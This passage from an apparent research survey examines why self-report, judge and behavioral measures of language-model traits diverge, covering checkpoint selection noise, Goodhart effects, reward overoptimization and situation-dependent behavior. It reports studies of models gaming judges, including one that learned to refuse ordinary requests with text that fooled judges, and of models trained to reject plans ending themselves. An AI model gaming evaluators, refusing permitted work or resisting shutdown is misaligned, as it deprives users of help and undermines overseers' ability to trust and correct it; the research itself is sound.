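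Fixed prompts give precise scores partly because they are always the same, which also makes them easy to train on. They can end up in the training data, or developers can use the scores to choose between checkpoints. Choosing checkpoints by score is enough to distort the scores, even if the model never trains on the prompts.

Suppose ten checkpoints have the same level of a trait, and a developer keeps the one with the best score on the 20 prompts above. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of .06, and the best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will look about .09 points better than it is. Sampling new replies to the same prompts removes less than half of that advantage. The rest comes from how the checkpoint responds to those particular prompts, and removing it requires new prompts.

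Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behavior, picked the two with the clearest shifts, and wrote new questions for both. Harmful training lowered the score for declining extra resources and powers by about 18 points in the first test and by 12 on the new questions. The first estimate was very imprecise, and some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a measure because it showed a large effect.

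A developer can avoid most of this trade-off by giving the same new prompts to the reference checkpoint and the current one at the same time. The comparison is then as precise as one with reused prompts, and neither checkpoint could have been trained or selected on the new prompts. The developer has to write the prompts and run the old checkpoint again.

### Persona drift under six training objectives

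In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show how a real change can be hard to tell from noise early in training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems using six training objectives, with the same data and settings for each. At training budgets between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens (words or word fragments), they asked the model questions about the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The score, a form of self-report, was the probability the model gave to the answer that fits the trait.

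At small and medium budgets, most of the shifts lay within the confidence intervals, so the researchers could not distinguish them from no change. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, self-reported Dark Triad traits clearly increased under three objectives:

- supervised fine-tuning
- direct preference optimization, a form of preference training
- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model connects the behavior with the request

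Two other objectives showed no significant drift at any budget: ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference comparison, and KL-regularized fine-tuning, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that persona changes emerge only after sustained training. That may be right, but a slow drift from the start would also produce small early shifts inside wide intervals. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change the data still allow. If a score rises by .05 with a standard error of .085, the 90 percent interval runs from −.09 to .19, so it is accurate to say that any change is probably smaller than .19, but not that there was no change.

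The self-reports also moved differently from one behavioral measure, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Inoculation prompting produced about as much persona drift as supervised fine-tuning but left the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Jailbreak compliance isn't a Dark Triad trait, so this isn't strictly a gap, but a developer who watched only the self-reports would have missed an important difference between the two methods.

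### Validity scales for self-report

Clinical psychologists' questionnaires include validity scales to detect response styles, such as careless, exaggerated or defensive answering, before anyone interprets the trait scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted the idea to models' reports of their own confidence. Twenty models answered 524 items and, after each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli computed six indices and set fixed limits for four of them.

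| Index | What it measures | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| L | share of wrong answers the model keeps | .95 or more |
| K | share of wrong answers it bets on | no fixed limit |
| F | share of answers it withdraws on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs | .50 or more |
| Fp | share of correct answers it withdraws | .50 or more |
| RBS | withdrawal rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones | above 0 |
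| TRIN | share of its most frequent choice, keep or withdraw | no fixed limit |

Four of the 20 models crossed at least one limit, which made them invalid. Of the other 16, 14 were significantly more likely to keep an answer when it was correct, although the average correlation between keeping an answer and its correctness was only .18. None of the invalid models showed this pattern. Three had correlations close to zero. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew most of its correct answers, so its choices still predicted correctness, but in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −.80.

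The limits catch extreme response styles better than mild ones. Cacioli tested them on eight artificial response patterns, and one that kept 80 percent of answers at random passed as valid, though it contained no information about correctness. The RBS limit can fail a model by chance, because it has no margin for noise. Gemma 1B failed on a difference of .028, while random answering produces differences with a standard deviation of .070. Passing in one format also doesn't guarantee passing in another. Twelve models' validity profiles differed depending on whether they judged an answer they had already given or chose an approach beforehand.

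Only part of this carries over to traits. A developer can check at every checkpoint whether a model gives the same response to nearly everything, contradicts itself on reversed items, or changes its answer when an item appears twice. If the result of one of these checks changes along with the self-report score, response style is a plausible cause. But using L, K, Fp and RBS requires knowing which answers are correct, and there is no answer key for statements about a model's character. The closest substitute is the model's behavior, but comparing self-reports with behavior reproduces the disagreement that the developer is trying to explain.

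Validity scales will also miss a model that recognizes what each item measures and gives the flattering answer every time, because those answers are consistent and repeatable.

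## Disagreement caused by training on one of the measures

When a developer rewards a score, training changes the model in whatever way most easily raises that score. If the easiest way is to strengthen the trait, all the measures should move. If another change raises the score more easily, the rewarded score moves away from the other scores, and repeating the measurements reproduces the gap.

### How a rewarded score separates from the trait

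Suppose a developer wants a warmer model and uses a judge model's warmth ratings as the reward. The model writes several replies to each prompt, the judge rates them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. Some replies score well because they respond carefully to the user's problem, and others because they open with a sympathetic phrase. A stock phrase fits almost any prompt, so the model can learn to use one faster than it can learn to respond carefully. After enough training, most replies contain the phrase, and the ratings have risen more than the model's warmth has.

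In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to compression. A score reduces many features of a reply to one number, so a careful reply and a superficial one can get the same score, and training favors whichever is easier to produce. Training also pushes the model toward kinds of reply that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are less accurate. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model already produced each flaw by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The product usually predicted which flaw the model would exploit first.

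In the measurement model from the first section, the stock phrase adds to the judge rating's channel-specific shift, and the divergence grows with it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

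- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors. The previous section's example, where the best-scoring of ten equal checkpoints looked .09 points better than it was, is a case of this.
- **Extremal:** optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer replies may be more considerate up to a few hundred words, but not at several thousand.
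- **Causal:** the developer acts on something that goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Warm replies may tend to mention the user's name, but training a model to mention names doesn't make it warm.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the measure. A model that behaved cautiously only when it recognized a test would be an example.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error to select for. It is also the easiest to calculate. If the score is the trait plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then:

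expected gain in the trait = gain in the score × variance of the trait / (variance of the trait + variance of the noise)

The ratio on the right is the reliability from the previous section. With a reliability of .62, a model selected for scoring one point above average has an expected trait level .62 points above average. The expected trait level still rises with the score, but by less.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have heavier tails than the goal, then among the top scores, the goal tends to be lower as the score gets higher. A judge that is usually accurate but occasionally gives a very high rating to a worthless reply has errors of roughly this kind.

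### The curves of proxy and gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a score diverges from the goal it is meant to measure as optimization continues. They used reward models, which are judges that output only a number. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of replies instead. They used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

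They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. In one method, best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks the best. The other was reinforcement learning. To measure how far optimization had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as they become less alike. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score *R* followed these formulas:

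best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α sets how quickly the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. The proxy score kept rising roughly linearly with *d*. The best-of-*n* formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

As an invented example of what this means for a gap, suppose α is 1, β is 0.2, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of *d*.

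| *d* | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 25 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The gap opens from the beginning, while the gold score is still improving. By the time the gold score peaks, the gap is already larger than the score. The gap can therefore widen while the trait is improving, after it has stopped improving or while it is getting worse, and the direction of the held-out score shows which.

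Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional, and they think extremal effects cause most of the later decline. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data for the proxy also helped, but the improvement didn't follow a clean formula, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this when discussing their work. A larger language model gained less from optimization but had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

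Penalizing KL divergence, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing training methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-*n* for the same effect.

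Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to models trained this way, using their win rate as judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

All these gold scores came from models. Gao and colleagues note that real reward models may be substantially correlated, and that the labels used to train them may not match what people intended. Their models were also too weak to produce adversarial effects, so they advise caution in extrapolating the curves.

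### Training on judge ratings

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the proxy-and-gold design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers. It scored replies from 0 to 9 for following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers used these scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

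The judges that scored immediately had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. On 1,000 held-out prompts, most of the models trained with them eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge used in training. The gold judge's score for the same models rose at first and then fell. With a larger training judge, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but by the end it had collapsed for every judge size. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

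Both scores in that experiment came from judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to comparing two channels, because it compares a judge's score with a count of correct answers. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models to solve school mathematics problems, using rewards from a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer, and regularly tested them on 200 problems kept out of training. The table gives results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the start of training to step 150.

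| Judge used as reward | Answers the judge accepted (%) | Answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in every row while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Within a family, larger judges were harder to fool, but the three largest judges still differed widely.

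Flat accuracy might only mean that the training didn't work. Wang checked this by rewarding correct answers directly. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then gained about 5 percentage points on a bigger test, so the judge caused that model's flat accuracy. The smaller model had no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat result in the last row is weak evidence against the judge. Its fall to 2 or 9 percent accuracy is stronger evidence, because it finished at 32 percent when rewarded for correct answers.

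After 50 steps of training with the 3B judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 points on randomly sampled answers but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next word. Training had made the model more likely to give the answers that were already most likely. The same thing happened when the reward was correct, so it isn't a sign of gaming. But a developer who counts behavior in answers sampled at a high temperature could mistake this loss of randomness for a change in the trait.

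These experiments suggest that when a developer trains on a judge's trait ratings, that judge's ratings should rise most. Ratings from a judge with different weaknesses should rise less or start to fall, and behavioral scores and self-reports should change only as much as the trait does. The evidence is strong for overall quality and correctness but indirect for character, because neither study scored a trait and traits have no agreed gold judge. Trait ratings may be easier to game than correctness, since phrasing alone can convey warmth or caution, but this is an inference.

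Training on a general quality judge can also change the trait itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues list sycophancy among the surface features that raters reward. A model trained on such ratings may become more sycophantic in its replies and choices, and perhaps in its self-reports. The quality score has then been Goodharted, but the sycophancy scores could all be accurate and agree with each other.

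### Training on self-descriptions

The evidence doesn't clearly support the simplest prediction for self-report, which is that training a model on questionnaire answers will improve its answers to the questionnaire without changing its behavior.

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five models on personal essays whose writers had known Big Five profiles, with each trait either high or low. In some runs they also put about half the items of a personality questionnaire, with matching answers, into the training prompts and kept the other half for testing. During testing, they told the model which profile to adopt and checked whether its answers produced that profile.

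Fine-tuning reduced the variability of the answers by about 15 to 33 percent. Including questionnaire items in the training data made little further difference. For GPT-3.5 with a numerical answer format, the variance was 1.80 before training, 1.23 after training on essays alone and 1.32 when the training included items. Accuracy barely changed. No trained model reproduced more than three of the 32 possible profiles, compared with an average of one by guessing, and Gemma 7B had already reproduced three before training.

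The self-reports became more consistent without becoming more accurate, and a developer who checked only consistency would have seen an improvement. The study can't show whether self-reports diverged from behavior, because the researchers set no behavioral tasks and had nobody rate the generated text. They also trained each configuration only once.

Training on text in the model's own voice had broader effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each reaction as if by someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who held the opposite of one of these three beliefs. Very few reactions named the belief. They then tested the models on a questionnaire with 96 situations,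 each with one possible reply for each of the six beliefs, and recorded the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The training covered only immediate reactions, but the questionnaire also asked about general beliefs, coping, memory and explanations of events. On these untrained parts, models chose the trained belief in 31 to 41 percent of cases, 14 to 24 points above the 17 percent expected by chance. No questionnaire reply appeared word for word in the training data. In the model that the researchers checked for this, even the third of items least similar to the training text shifted by 15 points.

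The training changed behavior as well as questionnaire answers. On factual questions that the models could answer correctly, those trained on reactions that follow from believing oneself incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing, and it held in all five sets of models they tested. The ratio compares two trained groups, so it doesn't show how much each group changed from its starting point.

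The way the training data presented the sentences affected how far the change spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same sentences shifted the untrained parts by 22 points when written as the model's own replies, 16.5 points as another person's thoughts, and 11 points as examples on a therapy worksheet. This may help explain why Rajput and colleagues saw so little change in accuracy when they put questionnaire answers into prompts, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

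Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models on purely factual self-descriptions. They taught five models that "I" means one of five things: the model's parameters, the process now running, the whole family of related models, its objective or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 question-and-answer pairs, and they filtered out any statement of a wish, intention or value judgment. Then they described a plan to permanently end one of these five things and asked the model whether to approve it.

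Models became more likely to reject a plan that would end whatever they had learned to call "I". Rejections rose by 45 percentage points when "I" meant the parameters, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the objective and 24 for preferences. Across this measure and two measures of what the model would keep in a new deployment, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. Rejection rates for plans affecting the other four things fell more often than they rose, so the models did not become more protective in general. Hao and Ho also cite Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models to claim consciousness and then found changes in the models' preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring.

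These choices were hypothetical. A model's answer that it would reject its own deletion is a self-description, so the measure lies somewhere between self-report and behavior. Abstaining on factual questions, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, is stronger evidence because it is an action rather than a self-description.

Training a model on self-descriptions of a character trait could raise its self-report score alone, or it could also move the judge and behavioral scores, perhaps by less. Self-report rose almost alone when Han and colleagues used system prompts to make models describe themselves as agreeable. The evidence from training suggests that the other scores also move somewhat, at least when the training text is in the first person. It doesn't show that they move in proportion to self-report, so a model could still describe itself as much more cautious than it had become.

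### Training on behavior

When a model is trained on choices, the score that lags behind may be the inaccurate one. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character, for example, chose between washing machines described by five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers randomly drew hidden weights for each character's attributes, and the training data contained only the choices.

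This design gives three sets of numbers for every character:

- target preferences: the weights the researchers used to create the training data
- enacted preferences: the weights that best explain the model's choices
- reported preferences: the weights the model states when asked how the character would decide

Comparing the preferences the model enacts with the target preferences shows whether it learned the behavior. Comparing the preferences it enacts with those it reports shows whether its reports match its behavior, even if it learned the behavior imperfectly. The researchers asked for the reports in separate conversations and never trained the model on them.

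In a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the choices improved well before the reports did.

| Checkpoint | Enacted and target preferences | Enacted and reported preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model's choices fitted the training goal, but its self-reports did not. The choices accurately reflected what the model had learned, while the self-reports lagged behind. A developer comparing the two measures at that point could have mistaken the disagreement for Goodharting of the optimized measure.

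More training doesn't always close such a gap. All the Qwen3 models learned the choices well, with correlations of about .9, but in the comparison of model sizes only the 32B model began to recover accurate self-reports. In the 4B and 8B models, reported preferences ended up negatively correlated with enacted ones. Gemma 4 31B, from another model family, came to report its preferences well without the long delay. Self-reports can therefore lag temporarily or indefinitely, and model size seems to affect whether they catch up.

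Atkinson and colleagues also found that the learned preferences depended on earlier layers of the network in the later checkpoint. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a 14B model, its reports became much more accurate than with full training. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use it.

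Training can also improve behavioral scores without improving the trait they are meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that checking only final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. Similarly, a model trained on a behavioral test could learn responses that work only on that test. For example, a model rewarded for keeping its answers after "Are you sure?" might learn to keep its wrong answers too. Its flip rate would improve, but it would remain just as deferential in ordinary conversation, and its judge ratings and self-reports might not change.

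So when the behavioral score is ahead of self-report, the trait could have changed before the model's descriptions of it did, or the model could have learned a response tied to one test. The experiment with fictitious characters is only indirect evidence of such a lag for traits, because it used arbitrary preference weights that belonged to the characters rather than the model, and it included no judge ratings. A model's descriptions of its own warmth or caution draw on much earlier training, so they could lag longer than reports about an invented character, or change for unrelated reasons.

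### Gaming that leaves no gap

Liu and colleagues got a different result with the judges that reasoned before scoring. The training judge's score again rose almost to the maximum, but this time the gold judge's score also rose, slowly until roughly steps 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. By both scores, the models had improved.

The researchers then read 100 of the Llama model's replies and found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text that led the judge to rate it highly. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to guard against this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. The gaming also worked on a public benchmark with different prompts, a different judge (GPT-4.1) and direct comparisons between two replies. The Llama model beat the benchmark's reference model in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above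 much stronger systems. The other two models scored lower on this benchmark.

The likely reason is that the training judge had learned too much from the gold judge. The reasoning judges had first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers left out that step, the usual gap returned, with the training judge's score rising and the gold score falling. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for an effective training judge. The result also suggests that the training judge picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same replies earned undeserved high scores from both. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a related problem in which models and evaluators adapt to each other until they share blind spots.

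A little algebra shows why adding similar judges doesn't help. Suppose training raises the optimized score by *g* without changing the trait, and a held-out channel picks up a fraction *t* of that rise. Then:

divergence = (1 − t) × g

If *g* is one point and a second judge has a *t* of .9, the divergence is .1. That is smaller than the standard error of .12 in the previous section's example, so the developer could not tell it from noise. Four more judges with the same *t* would also diverge by .1 each. A single behavioral count with a *t* of .1 would diverge by .9.

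Correlated errors also limit what a developer gains from averaging. For *k* channels with equal error variance and a correlation of ρ between any two errors:

error variance of the average = error variance of one channel × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

Averaging five channels with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20 percent of its original size. If the errors have a correlation of .8, averaging five channels reduces the variance only to 84 percent, and adding more channels cannot bring it below 80 percent.

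Agreement on ordinary replies is a poor guide to *t*. Before training on the judges, Liu and colleagues measured how well each agreed with the gold judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A 14B judge without reasoning but with scoring guidelines from the gold judge reached .90, and training on it produced a gap. A 4B reasoning judge reached .86, and training on it produced gaming with no gap. *t* depends on whether two judges make the same errors on the unusual replies that training eventually produces, and those replies don't exist when the developer chooses the judges.

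Self-report and judge ratings could also move together without a change in the trait itself. A model trained on first-person statements about its warmth may both endorse warmth on a questionnaire and write in the style that judges associate with warmth. Both scores would then reflect the same learned wording, even though they come from different measures. Contreras's finding that self-reports of responsiveness matched judge models' ratings better than they matched people's ratings is at least consistent with this. Wu and colleagues showed that self-descriptions can spread to untrained questions and to behavior, but their study included no judge ratings, so there is still no direct evidence that the two scores rise together without the trait.

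A held-out measure is therefore useful only if it fails in different ways from the measure used in training. In the experiment with reasoning judges, counting the requests the model completed would have exposed the problem, because a refusal doesn't complete the request, however persuasive its text is.

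## Disagreement because behavior depends on the situation

Scores can also disagree when a model behaves differently in different situations and each score is correct for the situation it was measured in. Psychologists argued for decades about the same problem in people.

### The person–situation debate

In the 1960s, most trait theories assumed that a trait is a stable predisposition with fairly general effects, so a conscientious person would be conscientious nearly everywhere. *Personality and Assessment* (Mischel, 1968) challenged that assumption. Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that psychologists kept finding between trait questionnaire scores and almost any measure other than another questionnaire (quoted in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder, 2009). A weak link between self-report and behavior therefore occurs in people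 as well as in language models.

Observed behavior also varied more than the theories implied. Researchers had looked for cross-situational consistency, meaning that people keep roughly the same rank order from one situation to the next. For example, the most talkative child at lunch should also be among the most talkative in class. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that psychologists had come to accept that correlations between behavior in different situations are typically low but above zero. In a later retrospective, Mischel wrote that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

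Defenders of traits replied that a single observation is a poor sample of a person. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, point out that many influences affect a response on one occasion, while averages over several occasions can be highly stable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging helps. If behavior in any two situations correlates at *r*, then for averages over two separate sets of *k* situations:

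correlation between the averages = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If behavior in any two situations correlates at *r* = .20, average behavior across two sets of ten situations correlates at .71, and across two sets of 25 at .86. A trait can therefore be real and measurable even though behavior in one situation poorly predicts behavior in another.

Mischel and Shoda accept that averaging shows how people differ overall, but object that it treats all variation between situations as error. In their comparison, climate averages show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only averages could not explain changes in the weather.

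### Stable if-then patterns

To find out whether the variation is more than error, Shoda, Mischel and Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded behavior in five situations: another child teased or provoked the child, another child made a friendly approach, an adult gave a warning, an adult imposed a time-out, or an adult gave praise. They then expressed each child's behavior relative to the average for that situation, to remove the effect of the situation, such as any general tendency for children to be more aggressive when teased.

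A child's profile across the five situations tended to reappear in a second sample of occasions, which would not happen if the remaining variation were noise. Mischel and Shoda report average correlations between the two profiles of .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not particularly aggressive after a warning. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns "if-then" relations and regard them as part of personality.

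Funder is more skeptical of if-then patterns because they are what remains after subtracting a person's overall level, and such remainders are hard to measure reliably. He cites a study by Fournier and colleagues in which people's overall levels had a stability of about .80 and their situational patterns about .30. He also warns against making traits ever narrower, because a trait narrow enough to fit each observation no longer explains anything. For example, someone may be dominant at work but not at home, and at home may decide how to spend money but not what to have for dinner.

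The same danger exists with language models, because a developer can explain away any disagreement by inventing a new situation for every gap. The camp study suggests that, at a minimum, the pattern should recur in a fresh sample of the same situations before a developer calls the gap context dependence.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalyzed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness. Students who described themselves as consistent did not behave more uniformly across situations than other students, but their situational profiles were much more stable. Their average stability correlation was near .5, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable at all. The self-reports therefore contained information about behavior that a comparison of overall levels would have missed.

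### Questionnaires about one specific behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire to test whether self-reports predict behavior better when the questions closely match the task. The Big Five items are deliberately free of context, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious." The other items followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which says that people's intentions predict their behavior. Those intentions are shaped by their attitude toward the behavior, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. These items name the behavior and the setting, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about .47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

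The models did four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** the number of cards a model turned over in a game with rewards and penalties.
- **Sycophancy:** the flip rate on moral dilemmas.
- **Honesty:** how well a model's confidence in factual answers matched their accuracy, and how it changed on a second look.
- **Implicit bias:** the strength of stereotyped associations in a word-sorting test covering six domains.

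Each task had two opposite policies, such as using independent judgment or deferring when uncertain. The specific questionnaire covered one policy at a time, and the researchers scored how closely the behavior matched that policy. They ran both versions under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, producing about 54 pairs of scores for each model and task. The correlations therefore describe variation within a model, not differences between models.

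When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the specific items correlated with behavior at .25 on average, or .40 without the implicit-bias task. The best Big Five trait for each of the other three tasks reached only .06 or .07. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, and about four would be expected by chance.

The comparison was not quite even, because only the specific items named the policy the researchers used to score behavior. The Big Five answers were also less reliable under these settings than under persona prompts, partly because GPT-4o mini gave nearly constant answers. But low reliability can't explain the whole difference, since even a reliability of .50 would reduce a true correlation of .20 only to .14.

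The researchers then moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations. The first two columns of numbers give the correlation between self-report and behavior. The last two show how well each score in one arrangement matched the same score in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
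| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The honesty correlation largely persisted, the sycophancy correlation disappeared, and the drop for risk-taking was within the margin of error. Results also varied widely between models. With all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

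### Why the sycophancy result depended on the conversation

When the questionnaire and the behavioral test share a conversation, the model's questionnaire answers are part of the text it processes during the test. A model that has just rated independent judgment highly may then act in line with that rating. In 99.7 percent of runs that followed the questionnaire about independent judgment, the model gave up none or almost none of its answers. In separate conversations, several models that had almost never given up an answer gave up 75 to 100 percent of them.

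The self-reports were fairly stable across the two arrangements, so the collapse came from a change in behavior. The questionnaire altered the behavior it was supposed to predict, an effect psychologists call priming. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast priming with a common cause, where training has shaped both the self-report and the behavior, so the two stay related even when they are measured in separate conversations.

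A developer who puts the questionnaire first in a shared conversation could therefore get a low sycophancy score and good agreement between the channels, but neither would hold for a user who starts a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for safety tests. Developers also have to keep the same arrangement across checkpoints, because switching from a shared conversation to separate ones could produce a large divergence even without any training.

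Implicit bias scores, by contrast, were almost identical in both arrangements, which fits the researchers' explanation that the associations come from training and are barely affected by a few questions beforehand. The scores also correlated with self-report in both arrangements, but negatively, so the two measures don't agree. Kocielnik and colleagues liken this to a pattern in people, where a strong motivation to suppress bias can go along with more biased associations. The correlations were most negative in the two Claude models (−.97 and −.95) and weak or absent in three others. The researchers suggest that safety training changed what models report more than it changed their associations, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

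The negative correlation may have a simpler explanation, because the correlations combine both versions of the questionnaire. Suppose a model always rates unbiased sorting 5 and intuitive sorting 2, and always produces the same strongly stereotyped associations. Its behavior fits the policy it rated lower, so the correlation is −1 even though neither the ratings nor the bias changed. The negative result is therefore good evidence of a stable gap between what models endorse and how they sort words, but weaker evidence that a model becomes more biased when it endorses fairness more strongly.

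Giving the models a fixed character did not restore the lost agreement. When Kocielnik and colleagues had each model play 30 characters, self-reports became more stable in three-quarters of the model-task combinations. But no additional model showed a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, and the average correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. Han and colleagues had also found that persona instructions changed self-reports far more than behavior.

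These results support matching the questionnaire to the task, but they also show that the match depends on the text that comes before the task as well as the wording of the items. All the tests used short, scripted exchanges, so longer conversations or work with tools could give different results.

### Splitting the variance by situation

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variation in a set of scores by its source. *An application of generalizability theory to the consistency-specificity problem*, for example, used it to study how persistent 65 schoolchildren were in five situations. For a training run, checkpoints take the place of the children:

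score = overall mean + checkpoint effect + situation effect + checkpoint-by-situation effect + error

The checkpoint effect is a difference between checkpoints in the trait, averaged over situations. The situation effect raises or lowers the scores of all checkpoints in a given situation. The checkpoint-by-situation effect is the pattern across situations that is specific to one checkpoint, which corresponds to the children's if-then profiles.

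In this invented example, the scores are the percentages of replies that were sycophantic:

| Checkpoint | Quiz | Feedback on writing | Personal advice | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Mean | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is typical for 100 replies, so the error variance is 25. The other components follow in three steps:

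1. Subtract the situation means. This leaves +10, 0 and −10 for checkpoint A, and −10, 0 and +10 for B. The squares add up to 400. Dividing by the 2 degrees of freedom gives 200, and removing the error variance leaves 175 for the checkpoint-by-situation effect.
2. The situation means differ from the overall mean by −20, 0 and +20. Their squares add up to 800, or 1,600 when counted once for each checkpoint. Dividing by 2 degrees of freedom gives 800. Subtracting the 200 from the first step and dividing by the two checkpoints leaves 300 for the situation effect.
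3. The checkpoint means are equal, so the estimate for the checkpoint effect is zero. (The formula gives a negative number, which by convention counts as zero.)

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the trait overall) | 0 | 0% |
| Situation | 300 | 60% |
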